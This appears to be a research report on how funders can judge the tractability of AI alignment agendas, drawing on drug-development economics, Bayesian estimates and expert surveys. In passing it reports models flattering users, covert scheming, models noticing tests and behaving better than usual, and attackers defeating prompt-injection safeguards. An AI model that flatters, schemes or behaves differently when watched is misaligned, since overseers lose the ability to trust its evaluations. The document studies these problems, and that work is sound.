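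The best problems for this purpose have the highest expected return on a researcher's time, and some are easy. If problems are equally valuable and differ only in difficulty, the model predicts too much work on the easiest. Competition can therefore explain why companies would neglect a project that would probably succeed but is slower or less rewarding than another, but not why they would neglect feasible work in general.

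The result depends on researchers duplicating each other's work. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) models research without this duplication, so it can be right to put everyone on the best project. But companies in the model still choose badly, because they race for easy, less valuable projects. They also take on difficult inventions if they can keep more of the value, and this second distortion can work against the first.

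*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) explains the race using the example of a vaccine and a drug for the same disease. Whichever is invented first has its full value, which is 10 for the vaccine and 6 for the drug. The second is worth half its full value, because the first has reduced the need for it. Inventing the vaccine first therefore gives a total of 13 (10 + 3), and inventing the drug first gives 11 (6 + 5).

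Now suppose the drug is twice as easy to invent. In a given period, a company's expected reward from working on it is proportional to 2 × 6 = 12, compared with 10 for the vaccine. If there are few companies, each has a good chance of winning the second race too, so it has some reason to care which invention comes first. With many rivals, that chance is small, so each company chooses mainly by the immediate reward. A bigger market attracts more companies, which makes the race for the drug worse. A planner in charge of all those companies would start with the vaccine, because with so many people at work both inventions would arrive soon.

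COVID-19 provided a test. Vaccines made up 46% of new COVID-19 projects before 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 19% between then and June. Companies kept starting vaccine projects at about the same rate but started many more on treatments, especially existing drugs they hoped to reuse. Many of the companies that joined later had never worked on vaccines, which explains part of the drop. But among companies with experience of both vaccines and drugs for infectious diseases, the share choosing vaccines also fell, from 76% to 51%.

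Bryan and colleagues estimate that a planner would have had 74% more companies working on vaccines. Only 10.2% of this gap would have remained if companies had earned the full social value of their inventions. In this case, companies' inability to capture that value mattered much more than racing. The estimate assumes that companies expected vaccines to take as long to develop as they had in the past.

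### Does investment follow the payoff?

If poor payoffs explain why companies neglect some research, better payoffs should attract more of it. The comparison with blood cancers supports this. Budish and colleagues use it to estimate that shortening the delay by a year raises research investment by 7% to 23%. They also cite several studies that link drug research to market size, including Finkelstein's 2004 study of the vaccine industry. But the patent studies they cite found little sign that stronger protection leads to more research.

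An advance market commitment is a promise, made before a product is on the market, to buy it if it meets certain standards. Donors used one for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Suitable vaccines were already at a late stage of development, so that case is better evidence of whether a promise can get vaccines made and delivered than of whether it can start new research.

In theory, the terms of the promise matter as much as the amount. Bryan and colleagues argue that the buyer should commit to paying what the vaccine was worth at the outset, even if a drug appears first and reduces the need for it. In their example, the buyer would still pay 10 once the drug existed, instead of 5. Subsidies for difficult, high-value projects could also work, as could joint ventures between rivals. A general research subsidy would backfire, because it would attract more companies without giving them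 a reason to choose the vaccine.

Bryan and Lemus reach a similar conclusion about patents and prizes. A good policy has to account for inventions that companies could have made but didn't, whereas a patent or prize rewards only what someone has invented. Another version of their abstract, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), adds that such policies may leave society worse off than no policy.

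Governments have turned to subscriptions for antibiotics. The health system pays a company a fixed amount each year for a guaranteed supply, regardless of how much is used, so the company no longer loses money when doctors hold the drug in reserve. By early 2024, Britain, Sweden, Japan and Canada had launched or proposed such payments, but Congress had not yet passed a US version, the PASTEUR Act. Wells and colleagues say that the early schemes seem to have improved access to the antibiotics they cover, though better access doesn't necessarily mean more investment in new ones. They also warn against relying on a single payment at approval, because a new antibiotic can take up to ten years to become established and a small company may run out of money first.

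Large companies have continued to withdraw. CIDRAP News' *Report highlights 'spots of progress' in a challenging landscape for new antibiotics* (2026) reports that their pipeline of drugs against resistant infections shrank from 92 candidates to 60 after 2021, and that GSK has 30 of those left. This doesn't prove that subscriptions fail, because a new medicine can easily take ten years to develop and a few national schemes may be too small to change a global company's plans.

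### A checklist for other fields

Whether these causes apply to another field of research depends on the following conditions:

- Low appropriability: people can benefit from a result without paying for it, or they pay only when they use it although much of its value lies in having it ready. Projects that reach their technical goal will then often fail to recover their costs.
- Delay: a result takes years to prove, there is no trusted early measure of success, and the funder's claim to the reward runs out or the funder is less patient than society. Patient funders will then do a larger share of the slow work.
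- Competition: several teams can choose the same problem, the first to solve it takes most of the reward, and researchers are scarce enough that crowding one problem leaves another short. As more teams enter the field, the work will then shift towards quick or popular problems.

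## How can the success rate of an alignment agenda be estimated from its record?

To apply these conditions to AI safety, a funder first needs some idea of which agendas are likely to succeed. Lo and colleagues could estimate this for drugs by counting past outcomes, because thousands of drug programmes have finished, developers all use the same trial phases and register most trials before they know the results, and a regulator decides whether each drug may go on sale.

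Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, leaves no such record. No regulator rules on whether a method works. Researchers don't have to register their experiments, so a team can drop a failed method without anyone outside knowing. And no one can directly observe the result that matters most, a lower risk of catastrophe. The central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast AI development should go, is how much danger a month of safety research removes, because nobody has measured it.

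Any estimate therefore has to rely on surrogate endpoints, which are measures used in place of the outcome itself. Regulators accept blood cell counts as surrogate endpoints in leukaemia trials. But nobody has shown that a company's use of a safety method predicts fewer disasters as well as those counts predict how patients fare.

### Five stages in place of trial phases

For an alignment agenda, the closest substitute for a drug's trial phases is a series of stages that leave public evidence. Much of the evidence for the later stages comes from system cards, the documents AI companies publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards.

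| Stage | Evidence that a method has reached it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Effect on a small model | A paper that compares models with and without the method | A small model may be unable to do what the method should prevent, such as deceive its overseers |
| 2. Replication | A separate team finds an effect of similar size | Teams seldom publish failed replications, and a team that reuses the original code repeats its errors |
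| 3. Effect near the frontier | A dated test on one of the most capable models of the time | The model may recognise the test and behave better than usual |
| 4. Use in a deployed model | A system card that names the method and its purpose | The company may value the method for commercial reasons, or other safeguards may do the real work |
| 5. Lasting effect | The same result on at least two later generations of models | Developers may have trained the later models to pass the test |

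Stage 4 is the best match for a drug's approval, since a company either uses a method or doesn't, and the decision has a date. But it is a weaker sign of quality, because an AI company decides for itself what to use, while a drug company has to persuade a regulator with evidence from controlled trials.

A safeguard can reach stage 4 and still fail often. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, became less successful during 2025. But sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed only about 7% of the time. The same safeguard would then have a success rate of about 93% in a test with one attempt and 50% in a test with ten, so an endpoint has to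 include the number of attempts.

Developers also combine several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, but this makes it hard to tell which ones work. If a model with five safeguards resists an attack, researchers can find out what each contributed only by removing them in turn and repeating the attack.

At stage 3, the main difficulty is that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Drug researchers try to keep patients from knowing which treatment they are getting, so that expectations don't affect the results, but it is hard to hide a test from a capable model. *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* (2025), a survey by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites work by the testing organisation Apollo Research in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly mentioned that it was in a test in 58% of scenarios, compared with 22% for the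 earlier Claude Opus 4.1. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal activity seems largely to distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

Deliberative alignment shows how an agenda's success rate can depend on whether models notice they are being tested. The technique, developed by OpenAI, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. When researchers tried it on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, signs of covert scheming fell about 30-fold. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that some of the fall may have come from the models noticing the tests. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere, and less clearly a pass at stage 3.

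A success rate also depends on the stage at which counting starts. Vaccines, for example, have lower success rates in studies that start counting before the first human trial. If half of all methods passed from each stage to the next, a method at stage 1 would have a 6% chance of reaching stage 5, while one at stage 3 would have a 25% chance. Two agendas with the same long-run prospects could therefore appear to have very different odds if one were counted from an earlier stage.

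### Learning from human feedback, 2017 to 2025

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has gone further through these stages than any other alignment method. People choose the better of two outputs. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, then trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The method reached stage 1 in June 2017, when Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People can easily recognise a backflip but would struggle to define one in code. The training took about 900 comparisons between short video clips.

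In September 2019, OpenAI researchers applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2, a text generator, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The results were mixed. In summarisation tasks, the model mostly learned to copy sentences from the article, because copying was accurate and the human raters liked it. A year later, the researchers used larger models and checked the raters' work more closely, and people preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones.

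In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models, which were trained with human feedback, the default in its API. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT followed that November, and training with human feedback became a standard part of building commercial language models.

Getting from stage 1 to stage 4 therefore took about four and a half years. The stages also came out of order. Anthropic published similar results from its own models in April 2022, three months after OpenAI had made InstructGPT the default, so independent replication at that scale came after deployment. The path-by-path method, which fills in missing drug trials, would credit the technique with stage 2 as soon as it reached stage 4. That is reasonable for a technique that others later confirmed, but it would hide the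 risk that companies deploy techniques nobody has replicated.

Stage 5 is harder to judge because the result depends on the endpoint. Human feedback has lasted through many generations of models, so it passes if the endpoint is continued use, but its record is mixed if the endpoint is that models do what people would want on reflection. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one, so a model trained on their preferences can learn to please them. The problem is likely to get worse as models take on work that human raters can't check.

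It is also a poor guide to how other alignment methods will fare, because it made the product much better. OpenAI could capture a large part of the benefit by selling access to a more helpful model. A method that makes models safer but slower may work just as well technically and still never reach stage 4.

Mathematical work on agent foundations has had a very different history. It became the main focus of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley in 2013. In 2016 the institute's researchers published an influential result on logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The theory did not lead to a standard method for training or testing language models. In 2024 the institute shifted its main effort to communications and policy because its leaders thought technical research was very unlikely to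 succeed in time.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the endpoint. The agenda produced theorems, but after 11 years it had not reached stage 1. Under a time limit like those for drug programmes, it would count as a failure. But a theory might prove useful long after its main sponsor moves on. These stages also favour experimental work, because stage 1 requires a model.

### Methods in the system cards of 2025 and 2026

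Several other methods have reached stage 4, according to the companies that use them. OpenAI describes some in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. Anthropic reports on others in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes how interpretability research, which examines a model's internal activity, became part of the assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

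| Method | Model | What the company does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness training | GPT-6 Astra | Makes the model harder to trick into ignoring its rules |
| A written constitution | Claude Opus 5 | Sets out principles for the model's behaviour and measures how well it follows them |
| Interpretability | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Finds the model's internal signs that it is in a test, and tries to suppress them to see how it then behaves |
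| Automated behavioural audit | Claude Opus 5 | Compares the model's alignment with that of earlier models |
| Blocking alignment evaluation | GPT-6 Astra | Holds back internal use until the model has gone through the evaluation |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | GPT-6 Astra | Watches the model's reasoning and actions during internal use |
| Monitoring of internal deployment | Claude Opus 5 | Looks for misbehaviour when the company's own staff use the model |

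Only the first two mainly aim to make the released model behave better, while the other five help the company find out how it behaves. The difference matters when a funder chooses an endpoint, because a monitoring method can work perfectly and still prevent no harm if the company ignores its warnings. A better endpoint for such methods would be a decision they changed, such as a delayed release. By this standard, the blocking evaluation for GPT-6 Astra has a stronger claim to success than an audit that only adds a score to the system card, because it can block the model's first internal use.

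Other methods have not got as far. In late 2025 OpenAI presented a proof of concept for "confessions", a method that trains a model to report its own misbehaviour. Another group used activation steering, which directly changes a model's internal activity, to make a model behave as though it were in real use despite strong clues that it was being tested. Both methods could still fail at any later stage.

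System cards list successes but not the failures needed to calculate a success rate. A company has to explain how it made its model safe but has little reason to describe the methods it tried and dropped. The cards also cover whole models in more detail than single methods. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. That change is relevant to stage 5, but it doesn't show which method, if any, had stopped working.

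Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly concludes that companies often apply safeguards inconsistently and that the overall effectiveness of those safeguards remains uncertain.

### The lag between models and published results

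Even a sound result may concern a model that companies have already replaced. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measures the delay between a model's release and the online publication of a study of it, using 1,845 publications that compared language models. The median delay was 474 days, nearly 16 months. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. Models at least a year old accounted for 16% of cases in 2023 and 69% in 2026.

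These figures cover language model research in general, and 88% of the publications were journal articles. Safety researchers often post their work online without waiting for a journal, so their lag is probably shorter.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured the gap in ability instead of days. They found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. They then scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's model was 10.5 points below the best model of the time. Among the 746 papers that gave test dates and had scored models, the gap was 3.5 points. Much of the larger gap may therefore build up between testing and publication, although researchers who record dates may take more care to use new models.

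Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers they examined in full text gave a test date. Without one, nobody can be sure whether a result belongs at stage 3, because a model near the frontier in January may be well behind it by December. They also estimate that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general from evidence about particular models.

An old result can still be correct. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications and other records, found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old when the record appeared. But a 500-day-old study may still be the best evidence on what a past intervention did, and a 20-day-old benchmark can mislead if its makers don't report how they set up the model. In alignment, age matters most for results that depend on what a model can do. A finding that human raters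 reward flattery may hold for years, but an estimate of how often a monitor catches a cheating model could be out of date after the next release.

### An estimate from six projects

Suppose an agenda has six finished projects, and companies have used the results of two in deployed models. Simple division gives a success rate of 33%, but with so few projects, one lucky result makes a large difference. It is better to combine the record with a prior, an estimate of the success rate made before seeing any results.

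A Beta distribution is a convenient prior for this. Two numbers, a and b, define it, and its mean is a ÷ (a + b). To update it, one adds the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b. Beta(1, 9) has a mean of 10% and carries as much weight as ten earlier projects, one of which succeeded. Two successes and four failures turn it into Beta(3, 13), so the new estimate is

(1 + 2) ÷ (1 + 9 + 6) = 3/16, or about 19%.

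If the prior is reasonable, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 4% and 40%. For industry vaccines, with 1,552 finished programmes, a similar interval would run only from 37% to 42%. Six projects are too few for a funder to tell an agenda that nearly always fails from one that succeeds as often as vaccines do.

The estimate also depends on how the funder treats projects that are missing or unfinished, and on the prior.

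| Assumption | Successes | Failures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six finished projects | 2 | 4 | 19% | 4–40% |
| Four more projects, all of which fail | 2 | 8 | 15% | 3–33% |
| Four more projects, all of which succeed | 6 | 4 | 35% | 16–57% |
| Eight more failures that nobody published | 2 | 12 | 13% | 3–28% |
| Six finished projects, with a 40% prior | 2 | 4 | 38% | 16–62% |

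Unfinished projects can bias the estimate in either direction. If the funder counts them as failures, a young agenda will look worse than it is. If the funder leaves them out, the estimate may be too high, because a success becomes public when a company announces it, while a failing project can stay "in progress" indefinitely. Time limits solve this problem for drugs, but alignment has too few finished cases to show what the limits should be, and a poorly chosen limit could mislead the funder. If a funder had given each method four years to get from stage 1 to a deployed model, learning from human feedback would have counted as a failure in June 2021, seven months before OpenAI made InstructGPT the default.

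Unpublished failures make an agenda look more successful than it is. In the table, researchers published only four of 12 failures, and counting all 12 lowers the estimate from 19% to 13%. A funder could reduce this bias by asking grant recipients to register each project at the start, with its endpoint and a deadline, and to report what happened. This would be cheap, and after a few years it would provide a record of the failures that system cards leave out.

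The prior affects the estimate most through the choice of reference class, the group of past projects that a funder treats as comparable. In the last row, the funder expects alignment projects to do about as well as industry vaccines, which doubles the estimate from the same record. Expert ratings could help set the prior, if experts can judge tractability well enough.

A funder can also divide the record in different ways. Suppose that three of the six projects took place inside AI companies and three outside, and that both successes came from the companies. With the same 10% prior, the estimate is 23% for company projects and 8% for outside ones. This difference is weak evidence for favoring company teams, because it rests on only two successes and companies may find it easier to adopt their own work whatever its quality. Narrower classes can show differences between projects that a broad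 class hides, but they leave very few projects to count.

It can be hard to choose which past agenda to compare a new one with. OpenAI's work on confessions, like learning from human feedback, is a training method from a company with direct access to its own models, which suggests good odds of success. But this comparison may be far too generous, because a model that reports its own misbehaviour is less obviously a better product than one trained on human feedback.

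The calculation also treats the six projects as independent, which they probably aren't. If they all used the same model and the same basic idea, they might succeed or fail together. The evidence would then be closer to that from one or two independent projects than six, and the interval should be even wider.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Some agendas have no successes to count. For example, nobody has found a reliable way to tell whether a highly capable model is hiding its goals, and nobody knows whether a solution would cost $20m or $5bn. Cotton-Barratt developed a method for problems like this in 2014.

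The method assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and that researchers will solve it once they have spent D dollars. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. The simplest way to express this ignorance is a log-uniform prior, in which every tenfold range of costs is equally likely. Once researchers have spent z dollars without success, they know that D is greater than z. If the highest plausible cost is y, the chance that doubling the total spending will solve the problem is

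ln 2 ÷ ln(y ÷ z).

With $10m spent and a ceiling of $10bn, the chance of reaching the answer by doubling the spending is 0.69 ÷ 6.91, or about 10%. There are three tenfold ranges between $10m and $10bn ($10m to $100m, $100m to $1bn, and $1bn to $10bn), and each has a one-third chance of containing the answer. A doubling covers about 30% of one tenfold range on a logarithmic scale, and 30% of one-third is 10%.

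If the extra $10m fails as well, the next doubling costs $20m and has about an 11% chance of success. The chance per doubling rises slowly as researchers rule out the cheaper possibilities, but each extra dollar adds less. An extra $1m adds about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of success when total spending is $10m, and about 0.2 points when it is $100m.

The estimate isn't very sensitive to the ceiling, y. If y were $1bn, a doubling would have a 15% chance of success, and if it were $1tn, a 6% chance. This is useful because few people could defend a particular ceiling. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no ceiling. Under that distribution, an extra dollar has an α ÷ z chance of success. The constant α would have to be estimated from a broad set of solved problems. An α of 0.15 would again give about 10% per doubling.

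*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* also uses a baseline of a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten further doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for a 10% chance of being solved. The essay argues that most solvable problems are easier than this, so tractability should vary by at most two or three orders of magnitude among the problems people analyse.

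The log-uniform prior represents ignorance, so it is wrong whenever a funder knows something important about the cost. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a large, predictable part. If a safety method can't work without a $500m experiment on a frontier model, then going from $10m to $20m has no chance of solving the problem, whatever the formula gives. The formula can also be wrong in the opposite direction, when a slow but certain solution already exists. If $100m of routine checking would solve the problem, the cost can't be much higher than that, and much of the probability belongs near $100m.

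The problem may also be impossible. If there is only a 50% chance that a solution exists below the ceiling, the chance of success from the next doubling falls from 10% to 5%. Cotton-Barratt adds a correction for problems that are clearly a long way from a solution, such as sending people to other stars. Their chance of near-term success may be close to zero even if a solution is likely eventually.

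The update after $10m of failed spending makes sense only if researchers would have recognised success, which can be difficult in alignment. A failed method can look successful because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves well, and a method that works may be impossible to distinguish from one that merely hides the problem. Many alignment problems also have no single threshold for success. For example, a monitor that catches 80% of sabotage attempts is useful even though it doesn't solve the problem.

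The price of research is also changing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If a dollar now buys ten times as much research as it did when a field spent its first $10m, the next $10m will buy as much as $100m would have then. The chance of success would rise from 10% to about 35%, provided the problem has not become harder. But stronger models could make it harder, since a method that controls today's models may fail on them.

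## Which agendas do experts rate as tractable, and how far can such judgements be trusted?

When an agenda's record is too short to show how likely it is to succeed, a funder can ask experts how tractable it is. The broadest survey of this kind, by O'Brien and colleagues, divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, starting with researchers who were first authors on important papers in each area, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated about ten areas each.

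For each area, they rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm", meaning more than 100 deaths or over $10bn in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10m of extra investment over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings on each statement.

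| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
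| 5 | Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 | 4 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 4 |
| 31 | Security of model weights | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 | 4 |
| 38 | Data auditing and filtering | 4.00 | 3.50 | 14.0 | 4 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 8 |
| 41 | Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 | 6–7 |
| 44 | Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 4 |
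| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11.0 | 11 |
| 60 | Analysis of features and circuits | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.9 | 6–7 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.7 | 3 |

Nine of the 15 areas that O'Brien and colleagues list as most promising are about evaluating or monitoring models rather than removing the causes of dangerous behaviour.

Several security areas scored highly for importance but not for tractability. They include access control, which limits who can reach a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and supply-chain integrity, which means checking that nobody has tampered with the hardware and software. Eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to make a model report what it knows even when people can't check the answer, scored similarly. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for the security work.

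Control research ranks 15th and data filtering 38th. The closest match for sparse autoencoders is the analysis of features and circuits, which ranks 60th, one place below embedded agency, a branch of agent foundations. These rankings depend on how O'Brien and colleagues divided the research into areas. For example, data filtering also fits an area on limiting what a model can learn to do during its initial training, and that area ranks 62nd, with a tractability of 2.8.

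Theoretical work ranked low, though not always because experts thought it was hard. Work on the limits of transformers, the design behind most language models, scored 3.67 for tractability, higher than data filtering, but it ranks 70th because its importance rating was only 2.33. Experts disagreed most about building AI systems with mathematically provable safety. That agenda's tractability rating averaged 3.33 with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so some of the 12 raters must have thought $10m would help a great deal and others hardly at all.

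### A ranking based on a handful of ratings

Only three experts rated the importance of forecasting emergent abilities, and all of them gave it 5. If one had given it 3, the area would have fallen from first place to sixth. Three of the top five areas, the tests for weapons-related, deceptive and cyber abilities, belong to one category of the survey, so the same four people probably rated all three.

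The rating for the area now in sixth place has much better support. This area is the detection of dangerous abilities that earlier tests have missed, including those a model deliberately hides. Sixteen experts rated its tractability at 4.25 on average, and they agreed closely, with a standard error of only about 0.1. The nine who rated agent monitoring also largely agreed. A funder has more reason to trust these two results than the top three.

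The list of the 15 most promising areas was supposed to include only those that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but it includes safety in multi-agent interactions, which got 3.86 for tractability, and the study of how language models reason, which got 3.50. The latter also appears in a separate table of important areas with low tractability. The list also omits two areas that met the rule, one on communication protocols and one on aligning AI with a plurality of values.

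Experts also rated their own fields, which they know well but may want to see funded. The ranking would still hold if everyone exaggerated equally, and O'Brien and colleagues hoped that matching people to their own areas would make any bias more uniform. They couldn't check this because the survey was anonymous. Those who rated embedded agency, at least, were not very optimistic about it. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both questions, which may mean that good opportunities are common or only that researchers believe in their own work.

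Another 29 areas, including every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, had too few ratings to rank. Their absence from the ranking is not evidence of how tractable they are.

### How the $10m question favours evaluations

A small team can build a new test in two years, and the test's results are a measurable advance. Secure hardware for model weights may cost far more than $10m before it protects anything, so asking what $10m would achieve understates its value to a funder who could pay for the whole programme.

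The two questions also don't fit together well, because experts rate the importance of solving the whole problem but the tractability of making significant progress on it. An expert could reasonably give two areas a 4 for tractability even if $10m would produce a tenth of a solution in one and half a solution in the other. The importance question also assumes that somebody applies the solutions, which makes evaluations look more important than they are, since companies can ignore the results.

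Multiplying the ratings also treats "agree" (4) as twice "disagree" (2), although the scale only puts the answers in order. The best area's promise score is less than five times the worst area's, but the real difference in benefit per dollar could be much larger.

### Security priorities and the cost of effort

A more recent survey used a formula that allows much larger differences. It was a joint project of Irregular, an AI security company, and the research institute RAND. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met at a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, to add ideas and rate each project's importance. Seven other experts rated the effort it would take, and researchers searched public sources for existing work of a substantial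 scale. They scored 68 projects as follows:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term measures neglectedness. If three groups already work on a project, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the project's value. Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted the 1 to 5 scale into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions the raters had seen.

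| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A shared hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for expert red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Guidance on responding to incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
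| Confidential computing (hardware that protects a model while it runs) | 42.73 | 0.02 |

The cheap, unglamorous projects ranked higher. Confidential computing scored about five times as high for importance as the resource hub, but the formula's denominator is roughly 2,000 for confidential computing and about 4 for the hub. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents also rated confidential computing higher for importance (4.57) than for tractability (3.43).

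The hub's first place depends on one expert's rating. The average and standard deviation of its importance ratings imply that 12 experts rated it and only one gave it the top rating of 5. If that expert had chosen 4, the hub's importance score would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness to about 0.33, well outside the top ten.

The count of existing efforts misses confidential work inside companies and governments, so the formula may overrate projects that companies are already pursuing in private. The count also gives every effort the same weight, whatever its size. Irregular sells red-teaming and auditing services, so it has a commercial interest in the results, and its staff helped design the method. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

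In their data, importance ratings for the same project had an average standard deviation of 0.89 on the original five-point scale. If respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' earlier survey disagreed as much about tractability, chance would account for roughly 60% of the variance between areas, because so few people rated each one. A half-point gap between two areas with four ratings each could easily be due to chance.

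### Peer review of medical grants

Experts could agree and still be wrong, so testing their accuracy requires comparing their ratings with later results. Medical research has far more data for this than AI safety. Review panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) give each grant application a percentile score, where lower is better. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these scores with later results for more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. After adjusting for the field, the year and the applicant's record, they found that a score one standard deviation worse (about ten points) was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations.

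The panels were better at recognising exceptional work. The research blog Nintil quotes the study's finding that the same difference in score was associated with 22.1% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. This matters for alignment because most of the value there may come from a few successes.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because few applications with worse scores now win funding. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variance in productivity. In a random pair with one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

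The two findings are compatible. Even within the top group, each percentile point of improvement was associated with about ten more citations on average. That adds up to many more citations for a funder with thousands of grants, but citations vary so much that the scores are almost useless for predicting which of two good proposals will do better. AI safety funders make far fewer grants than the NIH, so they have less to gain from ranking proposals precisely.

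Both studies looked only at funded grants, so they can't show how well panels reject bad proposals. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can spot serious flaws. They suggest that panels pick out the best 20% of applications, then award grants among these at random or according to the funder's priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one grant programme. Ratings of safety agendas may have the same limits. If so, a funder could use them to exclude the weakest agendas but not to choose between those ranked fourth and fourteenth. The comparison is loose, though, because NIH panels compare individual proposals rather than whole agendas, and citations don't measure how much harm research prevents.

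### Funders' predictions about their own grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, asks its staff to predict what will happen if it makes a grant. A typical prediction might be that the recipient has a 70% chance of reaching a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviewed the results across all the organisation's causes. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and had scored 743 of them as true or false.

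Prieto used the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction of 70% therefore scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, only a little better than that.

Its staff were well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 60% chance, for example, happened about 60% of the time. The main exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence. Slightly more than half of these came true, though there were only eight. The larger weakness was resolution, or how well the predictions separated events that happened from those that didn't. Staff scored 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 0.25, so they could seldom tell which grants would meet their goals.

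They could probably do better than this, because most of the predictions took seconds or minutes. Untrained volunteers in a large forecasting project scored about the same, at 0.21. But the people who made the predictions usually scored them too, and they may have chosen easy questions or scored themselves generously. Many of the questions were also about things like hiring staff or renewing a grant, and someone could predict these well without being able to predict whether a piece of alignment research would work.

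Reviews like this take time. GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective charities, made 660 grant forecasts between 2021 and 2023, but only 198 had a known outcome when it checked its record.

### Comparing the value of safety grants

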